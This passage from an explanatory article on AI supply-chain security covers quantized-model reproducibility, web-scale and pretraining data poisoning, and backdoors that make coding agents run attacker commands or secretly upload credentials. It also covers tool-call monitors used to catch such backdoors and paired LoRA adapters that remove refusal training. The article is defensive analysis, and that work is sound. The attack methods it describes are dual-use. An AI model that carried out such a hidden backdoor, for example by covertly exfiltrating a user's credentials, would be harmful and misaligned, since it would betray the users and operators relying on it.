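| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

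Two settings made the difference. One was the precision of each group of weights. The label "Q4_K_M" on a file suggests a standard recipe, but the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models at higher precision than that recipe prescribes. An outsider can read the actual choices in the file's header. The other was floating-point contraction. On x86 processors, common in PCs and servers, the newer llama.cpp release already left it off, so the correct recipe alone was enough. On ARM processors, Liu and Tsai had to turn it off themselves.

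The remaining failures had different causes. The older model's 4-bit file came from a release that adapts itself to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the environments that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file. On ARM, two 8-bit files each differed in one group of weights. The differences were in all-zero blocks, which the two processor types store as different codes with the same meaning. The files therefore fail a strict comparison even though the models are numerically identical.

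The recipe problem also appeared in other files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 available quantized versions of one of the newer models. They could rebuild none from the format name alone, but rebuilt all 23 once they had the recipe. The same was true of the 4-bit file of an IBM model. The same publisher made all of these files, so the success rate for files from other publishers could be quite different.

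"Bit for bit" in these tests refers to the weights. Liu and Tsai excluded the file's metadata, partly because llama.cpp records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the publisher's disk. In a GGUF file, the metadata also contains the chat template, so someone who checks a downloaded model this way would have to compare the template separately or could miss a hidden instruction in it.

### A small fix, and the contrast with Debian

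Switching off contraction seems to have almost no downside. Liu and Tsai found that, with default settings, the same model gave different files on ARM and x86 processors for three of the four formats they tested, but all four matched with contraction off. They also compared how well two 4-bit versions of one model predicted a standard text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with default settings, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They tested quality on only one model and one format. A proposal to make the change in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

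A publisher would still have to keep records of the inputs. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of them: hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the program version and build settings, and other parts such as the template. Repeating the conversion requires the original importance matrix, because using one that Liu and Tsai recalculated changed 141 of a model's 335 groups of weights. Independent parties could then repeat the conversion and post their results in a public log. The bicycle shop would only have to look up whether others had obtained the same file.

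The chain could reach back to the original developer. Volunteers usually convert the developer's weights to a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing them. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model and got a file identical to the published one.

Debian shows how much such work can achieve. In the tests that Liu and Tsai cite, over 96% of the packages in one Debian release came out identical when the project built them twice under deliberately different conditions. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0 of 198, because it measures whether repeated builds match, while 0 of 198 measures whether publishers kept the necessary records. Many of the differences that Debian's volunteers removed were also incidental, such as timestamps. The differences in a quantized model are in the weights themselves, so nobody can remove them afterwards. Publishers have to prevent them with a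 common setting or record the environment exactly.

### Accepting a near match

If exact matches are hard to get, a checker could accept a file whose weights are close enough to the rebuilt ones. Liu and Tsai tested this idea on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Building llama.cpp with contraction on instead of off changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, most of them very slightly. Deliberately moving a code to the next value typically changed a weight by about 20 times as much. A simple statistical test could therefore detect tampering spread evenly through the file if it affected enough weights.

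The tolerance has to cover every environment that an honest publisher might have used, and an attacker can make changes that stay within it. For the environments that Liu and Tsai measured, up to about two million altered weights could pass as ordinary variation.

A targeted attack needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai edited only the weights that represent a single word, keeping every change below the test's threshold. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. A draft standard for recording how models are made, which an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, includes error tolerances for each layer of a model. Liu and Tsai warn that checks with such tolerances are open to the same attack. An exact hash comparison would detect the attack because any edit changes the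 hash.

### Checking a random sample

A checker might try to save work by rebuilding only some blocks of a file, chosen at random. Suppose a file has 1,000,000 blocks and an attacker has altered 1,000 of them. Each random check has a 0.999 chance of missing the altered blocks, so the chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. That leaves about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

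In general, if an attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks, *k* random checks find at least one with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. For a 95% chance, *k* has to be roughly 3*N*/*m* as long as the checks cover only a small part of the file. The work grows quickly when the attacker changes less:

| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
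| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling detects widespread changes well but is poor at catching a careful attacker's edits. The edit that changed the answer about "hot" was confined to the weights for one word, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of the size that Liu and Tsai consider. If an attacker changed 100 of them, about 810,000 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checker would also have to download the original weights, about 14 GB, to confirm that the inputs were genuine. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer rebuilding the whole file wherever possible.

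The calculation applies only where the checker can recompute each block exactly. If a conversion without tampering gives slightly different blocks on another machine, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Sampling the blocks of a finished model also can't verify its training, because training doesn't produce the weights one block at a time. The checker would have to repeat the training run to recompute even a single block.

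### Faithful copies of harmful models

An exact rebuild shows that the conversion was honest, but the original model may still be malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher prepares full-precision weights that seem harmless and turn malicious only after quantization. The volunteer could convert such a model honestly and sign the result, and every independent rebuild would match. Liu and Tsai could not get the attack to work on a small model using its published code, but they treat the threat as real and believe rebuilding cannot detect it.

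Exaggeration is probably a more common problem than sabotage. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reused models from Hugging Face, and nine mentioned that a model's actual accuracy or speed often differed from what its publisher claimed. Two said they sometimes couldn't reproduce the reported results even when they followed the publisher's instructions with the same data and hardware configuration. The sample was small and consisted mostly of active contributors to the hub. The interviewees dealt with the problem by downloading several models and testing each on their own task. The bicycle shop would have to test its assistant the same way, for example by checking whether it can tell a brake pad from a brake lever.

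## What protects training data, and can poisoning be found afterwards?

By testing the support assistant, the shop learns how the model behaves on the questions that someone thought to ask. An attacker who can influence the training data can make the model answer those questions well and misbehave on other inputs. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

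A dataset is a dependency, since the model would be different without it, but a developer can't replace it in a trained model like a package in a website. If the date library turns out to be malicious, the shop changes one entry in its lockfile and rebuilds the website in minutes. A training example changes many of the model's weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again, so the finished file contains no separate part to remove. Deleting a bad example from the dataset therefore has no effect on models already trained on it. The developer can train again without it, at great expense, or train the existing model further on clean data and hope that the behaviour it caused fades. A compiled program doesn't keep its source code as a separate part either, but a programmer can correct the source and compile it again at little expense.

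Datasets also change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a supplier that changes how it cleans its data. The change enters the next training set with no new version number, and nobody can reconstruct it later unless the team recorded the state of the source.

### Datasets made of links

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B, one of the best known, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Publishing a list avoids the cost of storing the images and some problems with copyright and privacy. However, whoever controls a website on the day of the download decides which picture goes with the caption.

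Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this control was cheap. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can register them. The researchers looked up the domains in ten popular datasets and calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. For LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list, that is about 40,000 images.

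The buyer of a domain can replace its images but not their captions, and this limit turned out to matter little. In a test on their own machines, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests that arrived, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

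Training text has a related weakness. Many language models are trained on snapshots that Wikipedia produces twice a month. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. A volunteer may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, although editing limits and blocked accounts would keep a real attack well below that figure.

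### What the maintainers changed

In principle, hashes solve the problem of changing images, because the download program can discard any image that no longer matches the one the maintainer collected. After the researchers' warning, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash check for img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to turn the check on. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

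Users have a good reason to leave the hash check off. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original images from Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise changed the rest. A strict check would have thrown out those 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep them, but attackers know how to build a different image that matches it. Packages don't have this problem, because a registry has no reason to recompress a published release.

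For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended saving articles to each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors remove vandalism. Extending the time for review from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Like the waiting period for new packages, the delay helps only if someone checks for malicious changes during it. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

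Like a lockfile, a hash doesn't help if the content was already malicious when the maintainer recorded the hash. Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use, has no trusted original to compare with.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to measure the amount of data an attacker poisons as a share of the training data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, called this a poor way to compare them. Measuring by share also made large models look safe, because an attack that needs 0.1% of the data would require 260 million poisoned tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) against a model trained on 260 billion.

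A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model should write normally until it meets the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

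The main runs used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so larger models were trained on far more clean text. The table shows the share of the training text made up by 250 poisoned documents, at their average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Backdoor installed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
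| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger, where a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for a model over 20 times larger, so the additional clean data used to train the larger model did not weaken it.

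Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task), made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. This attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning data contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

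But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor in their main experiment would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied for reasons they could not explain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably objects that none of this proves 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

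### A backdoor that runs commands

An October 2026 experiment came closer to that case. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data, including practice at using a terminal.

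One trigger was a rare string of ten Asian punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on one company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything.

The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Some documents imitated a chat in which the assistant answers the trigger with the harmful command. Others, such as an invented commit message or manual page, stated as fact that the trigger calls for this command. The table shows the results for the second kind, measured once all the clean training was finished.

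| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation chats, the largest model reached only 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of replies more easily than a learned falsehood. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

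These percentages are the share of requests for which the model runs the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had a 1% chance, the result would be 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27.5%. An agent that meets the same trigger many times gives the attacker many chances, but the risk on any single occasion is lower than the table suggests.

At this rate, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with the largest model and the rare string. The agent still ran the command for 1.4% of requests with 2,500 poisoned documents, and for 0.8% with about 50,000. The smaller amount probably did better by chance, because each result comes from a single training run. These results show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but not that a few thousand documents are enough for a dependable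 attack. All three models saw the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the training data grows. The steady rise with model size is more worrying, although it rests on models of 4 billion weights or fewer.

### When the publisher adds the poison

The publisher of a fine-tuned model can poison it much more easily than a stranger who plants web pages can. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks with shell commands. In the poisoned copies, the system date was 2026 and the assistant added a second command that uploaded the user's credentials. The trained models added the upload command in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the upload, because the replies in the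 training examples didn't either.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. Across 161 training runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common at about 1,000. Clean examples kept the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

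For the bicycle shop, this would be the more plausible danger, because an unknown volunteer can publish a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face in an afternoon. The shop's assistant can start refunds, and the shop's owner reads the assistant's replies more often than its log of tool calls.

### Tracing models to their data

If someone discovers poison in a dataset, the next step is to find the models trained on it. Hugging Face has fields where publishers can name a model's training datasets and its base model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected these fields for all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025 (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Only 7.1% named any training dataset, while 29.6% named a base model.

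Most of those models are obscure, and better-known models can more often be traced to a dataset. Among about 152,000 models that had at least one "like" or were the ancestor of one that did, the researchers could connect roughly 26% to an identifiable dataset, sometimes through a parent model. The entries were often imprecise. Of 12,514 different dataset names, the researchers could match 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. A name also doesn't specify a version, so even an accurate entry may not show which files the developer used. Nothing forces a publisher who has poisoned a model to list the poisoned data.

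In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Other people had built many more generators from it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all, because no system connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

In 2023, users of an image generator had nothing like an SBOM to search, and the 2025 figures suggest that this is still true for most models. Removing entries from the list of links protects people who download the dataset later, but doesn't change existing copies or trained models.

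### Snapshots and datasheets

A team that trains its own models can at least record which data it used. DVC and lakeFS save the state of a dataset under a fixed reference, much as Git does for source code, so the team can link each training run to its exact data. If the dataset is a list of links to images, the team also has to save the downloaded images, because a snapshot of the list preserves only the addresses. The team can then repeat an experiment or find out when a bad file was added. The tools do not check whether the data was clean to begin with, and someone who downloads the finished model usually never sees the snapshot.

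Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to describe datasets for human readers. The dataset's makers answer a standard set of questions about what the data contains, how they collected it, its licence and its intended uses. The answers help developers avoid unsuitable data. But a datasheet is a statement by the makers with no built-in link to the exact bytes in the dataset's files, so it would stay the same if someone altered them.

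Signing would supply that link. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists signing, provenance tracking and scans for poison among the defences against an attacker who can influence training data. Like a signature on a model, a signature on training data would not show whether the contents are good.

### Filtering before training

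Developers already filter web text to remove duplicates and poor writing, and a filter might also catch poison, but the attacker can compensate by planting more. If an attack needs *n* documents to get through and the filter removes a share *r* of them, the attacker has to plant *n*/(1 − *r*). Getting 250 documents past a filter requires planting 2,500 if it catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A filter that caught 99.5% of Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents would still leave 2,500, the smallest number at which they saw any effect. They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must find almost every poisoned document.

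False alarms are less of a problem here than for the scanners that check model files, because a developer with trillions of tokens can throw away some harmless pages and lose little. But a filter can only catch poison that looks different from ordinary text. Long runs of random tokens should be fairly easy to spot, but an invented commit message that mentions a file path and a command looks like thousands of real ones.

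Searching the training data for a trigger would miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model to respond to a secret prompt without including the prompt or the response in the training text.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Most users never see the training data, so they would have to look for a backdoor in the model itself or in its behavior. Ordinary benchmarks don't help, because a backdoored model behaves normally on them. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger backdoored model scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average across 18 benchmarks. In the same study, tests meant to measure alignment also failed to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

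Three other methods worked on their models. The most practical one monitors the agent's tool calls and blocks suspicious ones before they run. A small classifier rates how suspicious each call is, and a language model then reads the conversation around the most suspicious ones to judge whether the user's request justifies them.

| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
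|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.5 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.7 seconds |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 2 seconds |

The detection rates are weak evidence about other attacks, since every harmful call in the test was the same upload command placed in a different conversation. The false alarm rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. At a false alarm rate of 1.73%, an assistant that makes 2,000 tool calls a day would have about 35 of them wrongly stopped. The shop's own rate could be quite different, because looking up a bicycle order is simpler than most shell commands.

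Someone who has the weights can also run the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, and watch for harmful calls made without the trigger. At a moderately raised temperature, one of the poisoned models made the upload on 1.28% of requests with a harmless date. An extra round of training by the attacker cut this to 0.66%, so more runs are needed to catch a careful attacker. The remaining method is to compare the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. A large hub could do this, but an ordinary user rarely has the original training recipe it requires.

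Other researchers try to identify the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces prompts resembling the trigger. One test model insulted the user whenever a prompt opened with a deployment marker, and the method's top suggestions were phrases about being deployed. None set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a clue but would still need to find the exact words.

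In all these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could check whether the results were correct. Nobody knows how many backdoors exist in published models, or whether real ones are similar enough to the planted ones for these error rates to apply.

### Models with public training data

A few developers publish everything, including the training text. Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, comes with its code, data and many checkpoints saved during training. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is a newer example. Anyone can search the data behind such a model for a suspicious phrase, which is impossible for most models on Hugging Face.

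Searching training data for poisoning works best after something has gone wrong. If an agent runs a strange command that contacts a server, an investigator can search the training text for the server's address and find the documents it learned the command from. Without such a lead, the investigator has to guess what to look for among billions of pages.

Openness also makes possible the closest equivalent to a software patch. Souly and colleagues used Pythia's published checkpoints to resume training from the halfway point with different data. A developer who knew when poisoned documents entered training could likewise return to a checkpoint from before then and continue without them. That would be less work than starting again but far more than updating a package, and everyone who had adapted the old model would have to redo that work on the new one.

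### Training data on the four tests

Tools exist for most of these practices, but few have an agreed specification, and hardly any reach the person who installs the model.

| Practice | Agreed specification? | Working tools? | Widely used or on by default? | Does the recipient check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for linked images | Partly; SHA-256 is standard, but datasets need not include it | Yes | No; some large datasets have none | Only if the user turns the check on |
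| Dataset versioning | No; each tool has its own format | Yes | No reliable figures | The training team can; users of the model usually can't |
| Datasheets | Yes, as questions for people to answer | A template is enough | No reliable figures | There is nothing to check automatically |
| Naming datasets on Hugging Face | Yes, a metadata field | Yes | No; 7.1% of models | No |
| Filtering for poison | No | Partly; general text filters exist | For text quality, but not specifically for poison | Only if the data is public |
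| Backdoor detection | No | Mostly research tools | No | Possible with a monitor on tool calls |
| Public training data | No single format | Yes, ordinary text search | No; a few model families | Possible, but laborious |

The bicycle shop can't apply most of these to a quantized model whose training data nobody has published, but it can limit what the assistant can do. Hu and colleagues recommend giving an agent as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky actions. The shop could cap automatic refunds and require an employee to approve anything larger. This limit works even if nobody knows the trigger, although refunds below the cap would still go through.

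## Can adapters, retrieval indexes, hosted models and agent tools be pinned to a known version?

Some parts of an AI application are files, and the bicycle shop can pin those by hash as it pins a package. If the shop keeps its own copies of the quantized model, the adapter and the retrieval index, they stay the same until somebody replaces them. The shop can't pin a model or tool server that another company runs by hash, because it doesn't have the files.

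Even pinned parts have to fit together. An npm package declares which versions of other packages it works with, and npm uses those declarations to choose a set. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI components have similar requirements that no package manager checks:

| Part | What it has to match | Likely result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The base model that its maker used in training | It loads, but its changes make little sense for the new weights |
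| Retrieval index | The embedding model that produced its entries | Searches return less relevant passages |
| Prompt | The format in which the model answers | The program that reads the answer finds nothing, or the wrong thing |

When two packages are incompatible, the build usually fails or the program reports an error. The mismatches in the table often cause no such failure or error, so the application keeps running, but its answers are worse, though still plausible. Cesarano and Monperrus base this argument on how the systems work. They did not measure how often it happens.

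### The index after an update

The shop's index depends on an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the shop built the index, a script split the manuals into passages and stored a vector for each one. When a customer asks a question, the model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the passages whose vectors are closest.

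Suppose that each vector has only two numbers. The old embedding model uses the first for brakes and the second for tyres, and the new one uses them the other way round. A customer asks why the brakes squeak. The index scores each passage by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

| Stored passage | Its vector, from the old model | Score if the old model reads the question as (0.9, 0.1) | Score if the new model reads it as (0.1, 0.9) |
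|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting brakes | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Inflating tyres | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both models work well with their own indexes, but the new model's question vector retrieves the wrong passage from the old index. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and none of those numbers has such a clear meaning, but two embedding models can arrange them just as differently.

The shop could get into this state through routine maintenance. The owner updates the embedding model along with the other software, but the script that builds the index runs only when a manual changes. If the new vectors had a different length, the database would normally reject the search and the owner would notice. If the length is the same, the search runs at normal speed without logging an error, and the assistant uses a page about tyre pressure to answer a question about brakes.

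Cesarano and Monperrus describe a team that, within two weeks, rebuilds its index with a new embedding model, tightens a filter on answers and edits its main prompt. When the answers get worse, the team can't tell which change was responsible unless it recorded the versions used for each response.

The shop can prevent the problem with little work by storing the embedding model's hash with the index and keeping the assistant from starting if the current model's hash is different. It can also keep a few dozen questions for which it knows the right passage, and check after every update that the search still finds those passages.

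Prompts need the same kind of test. The shop's prompt might tell the model to put the order number in a particular field, which a program then reads. If a new model writes the number in a sentence instead, a strict program reports an error, while a lenient one treats the number as missing and asks the customer for it again.

### Adapters on the wrong base model

Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's layers consist largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* alone and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices *B* and *A*:

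*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

Here *s* sets the strength of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, stores only 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 1% as many.

Training chooses *B* and *A* to improve one particular *W*. Another version of the base model may have matrices of the same size but with different weights. The correction can still be added to those matrices without causing an error, even though it was trained for the original weights.

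*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes such a case on Hugging Face. An adapter's public page listed it as suitable for Meta's Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as its base. When the researchers combined it with other adapters on Llama 3.1, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 21.7 percentage points. With a suitable adapter in its place, the score fell by only 9.2 points. Another adapter, which its publisher described as a coding specialist, had weights so close to zero that it did nothing.

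They then applied two checks to 80 randomly chosen public adapters. The declared base model had to match exactly, and the adapter had to change the weights by more than a minimal amount. Only 7.5% passed both. The other 92.5% aren't necessarily broken, because the first check compares names, and identical copies of a base model can have different names. But the checks did find real differences in a smaller set of four adapters for version 0.3 of a Mistral model. Two of the four named version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base.

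The adapter's configuration file has a field for the base model, so Cesarano and Monperrus slightly overstate the case when they write that no dependency specification records this link. But in the Llama case, the adapter loaded and changed the model's answers even though the field named a different model. A loading program could compare the two names and stop if they differ.

Adapters also have to work together. In the main experiment by Aharon and colleagues, adding four adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 60.3%, even though all four had passed the checks. At half strength, the score was 70.5%. A complete record of a tested model therefore has to include each adapter's strength as well as its hash.

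### Harmless alone, harmful together

Makers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, created pairs of adapters that left this training intact when loaded alone but removed most of it when loaded together. One adapter imitated Shakespeare's style and the other helped with mathematics, and each made Llama 3 better at the advertised task.

The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests from two standard test sets, as judged by the same classifier. On AdvBench, no model complied when it had no adapter or only one.

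| Model | AdvBench, both adapters | HarmBench, no adapter | HarmBench, one adapter | HarmBench, both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 80.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% or 4.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 91.1% | 11.5% | 4.0% or 10.5% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 83.9% | 5.6% | 0.9% or 1.6% | 60.5% |

A second classifier gave even higher figures for AdvBench, between 98% and 100%. The HarmBench results are better evidence of a general effect, because Ding had used other requests from AdvBench to make the adapters. Ordinary wording was enough to set off the behaviour. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

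The effect depended on the pair. When Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated one for programming, Llama 3 complied with 16.4% of the HarmBench requests with one and 4.3% with the other, compared with 16.0% for the programming adapter alone. One existing tool that inspects an adapter's weights classified both adapters as harmless, and another gave them scores that overlapped with those of ordinary adapters.

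A hub can't solve this by testing combinations, because 10,000 adapters can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. The shop needs to test only the combination it plans to run. If it adds a second adapter to make the assistant more polite, it should repeat its safety tests with both adapters loaded, even if each adapter passed on its own.

Ding made these adapters for an experiment and did not put them in public repositories, so the results don't show how common such pairs are. An attacker would also have to get a user to load both, perhaps by recommending them as a set. Accidental loss of safety training may be the more common risk. The programming adapter in Ding's control test was meant to be harmless but raised Llama 3's compliance on HarmBench from 5.6% to 16.0%.

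Red Hat advises operators to pin adapters by hash and keep them in a private registry. A server that downloads an adapter from a public hub each time it starts will load any change the adapter's publisher has made. Pinning keeps a combination of adapter and base model unchanged, but the combination still has to be tested for safety.

### What changes in a hosted model

The shop could have its gateway send each question to a model provider instead of running its own model. The provider keeps the weights, and the shop specifies a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the provider maps to a version of its choice. Like a version range in npm, an alias allows the application to change without anyone at the shop editing it.

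In the best-known report of such a change, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to the figures Cesarano and Monperrus cite from the study. The study's first release had reported a much larger drop, but it tested only prime numbers. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could fail such a test completely just by switching its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime".

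Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of non-prime numbers and got the 84% and 51% figures. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this balanced test, so the June version did hardly better. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed between versions, but much weaker evidence that it became less capable. The models it tested are also now more than three years old.

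Some providers of hosted models have let users choose a version by name. OpenAI's programming interface offered the two versions of GPT-4 under separate names, which allowed Chen and colleagues to compare them. Anthropic has also used dated names. An automated news summary by PulseAugur gives the example of claude-opus-4-20250514, to which the alias claude-opus-4-0 pointed. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they write that users of hosted models have no version selector and can't return to an earlier model.

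However, a fixed version is available only for a limited time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It publishes a list of retirements with recommended replacements and emails affected customers. Requests to a retired model fail. Deprecation comes before retirement, and Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after their release. It now publishes tentative retirement dates in advance and promises that some current models will be available until at least September 1, 2027.

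Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. The customers had to choose a replacement and test their prompts on it.

Companies that host other developers' models can set shorter deadlines. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, emails its customers 14 days before it retires a model, and typically supports the two or three most recent stable versions of each. If the retired model is open, customers can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them again someday, but until then nobody outside the company can use them.

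Requests to a retired model at least fail visibly, unless the shop has configured its gateway to send failed requests to another model. Then the shop sees no interruption, and its prompts start running on a model that nobody tested them with. The gateway should therefore record which model answered each request and alert the owner when it switches.

A fixed name also gives less assurance than a hash. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the software and settings used to run a model can alter its results even if the weights stay the same. A provider might also store the weights at lower precision to save money. Customers never receive the weights, so they can't check for either change directly and have to repeat a fixed set of test questions and look for differences in the answers. Nobody can retire the quantized model on the shop's own server, and its hash shows whether the file has changed.

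### How a tool server instructs the model

The shop's assistant looks up orders and starts refunds through a tool server. Most such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other large providers have since adopted. It works as follows:

1. The application asks the server what tools it offers. For each tool, the server sends a name, a description in plain language and a list of the inputs it needs.
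2. The application adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads.
3. When a customer asks about an order, the model picks a tool and writes a request for it.
4. The application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model.

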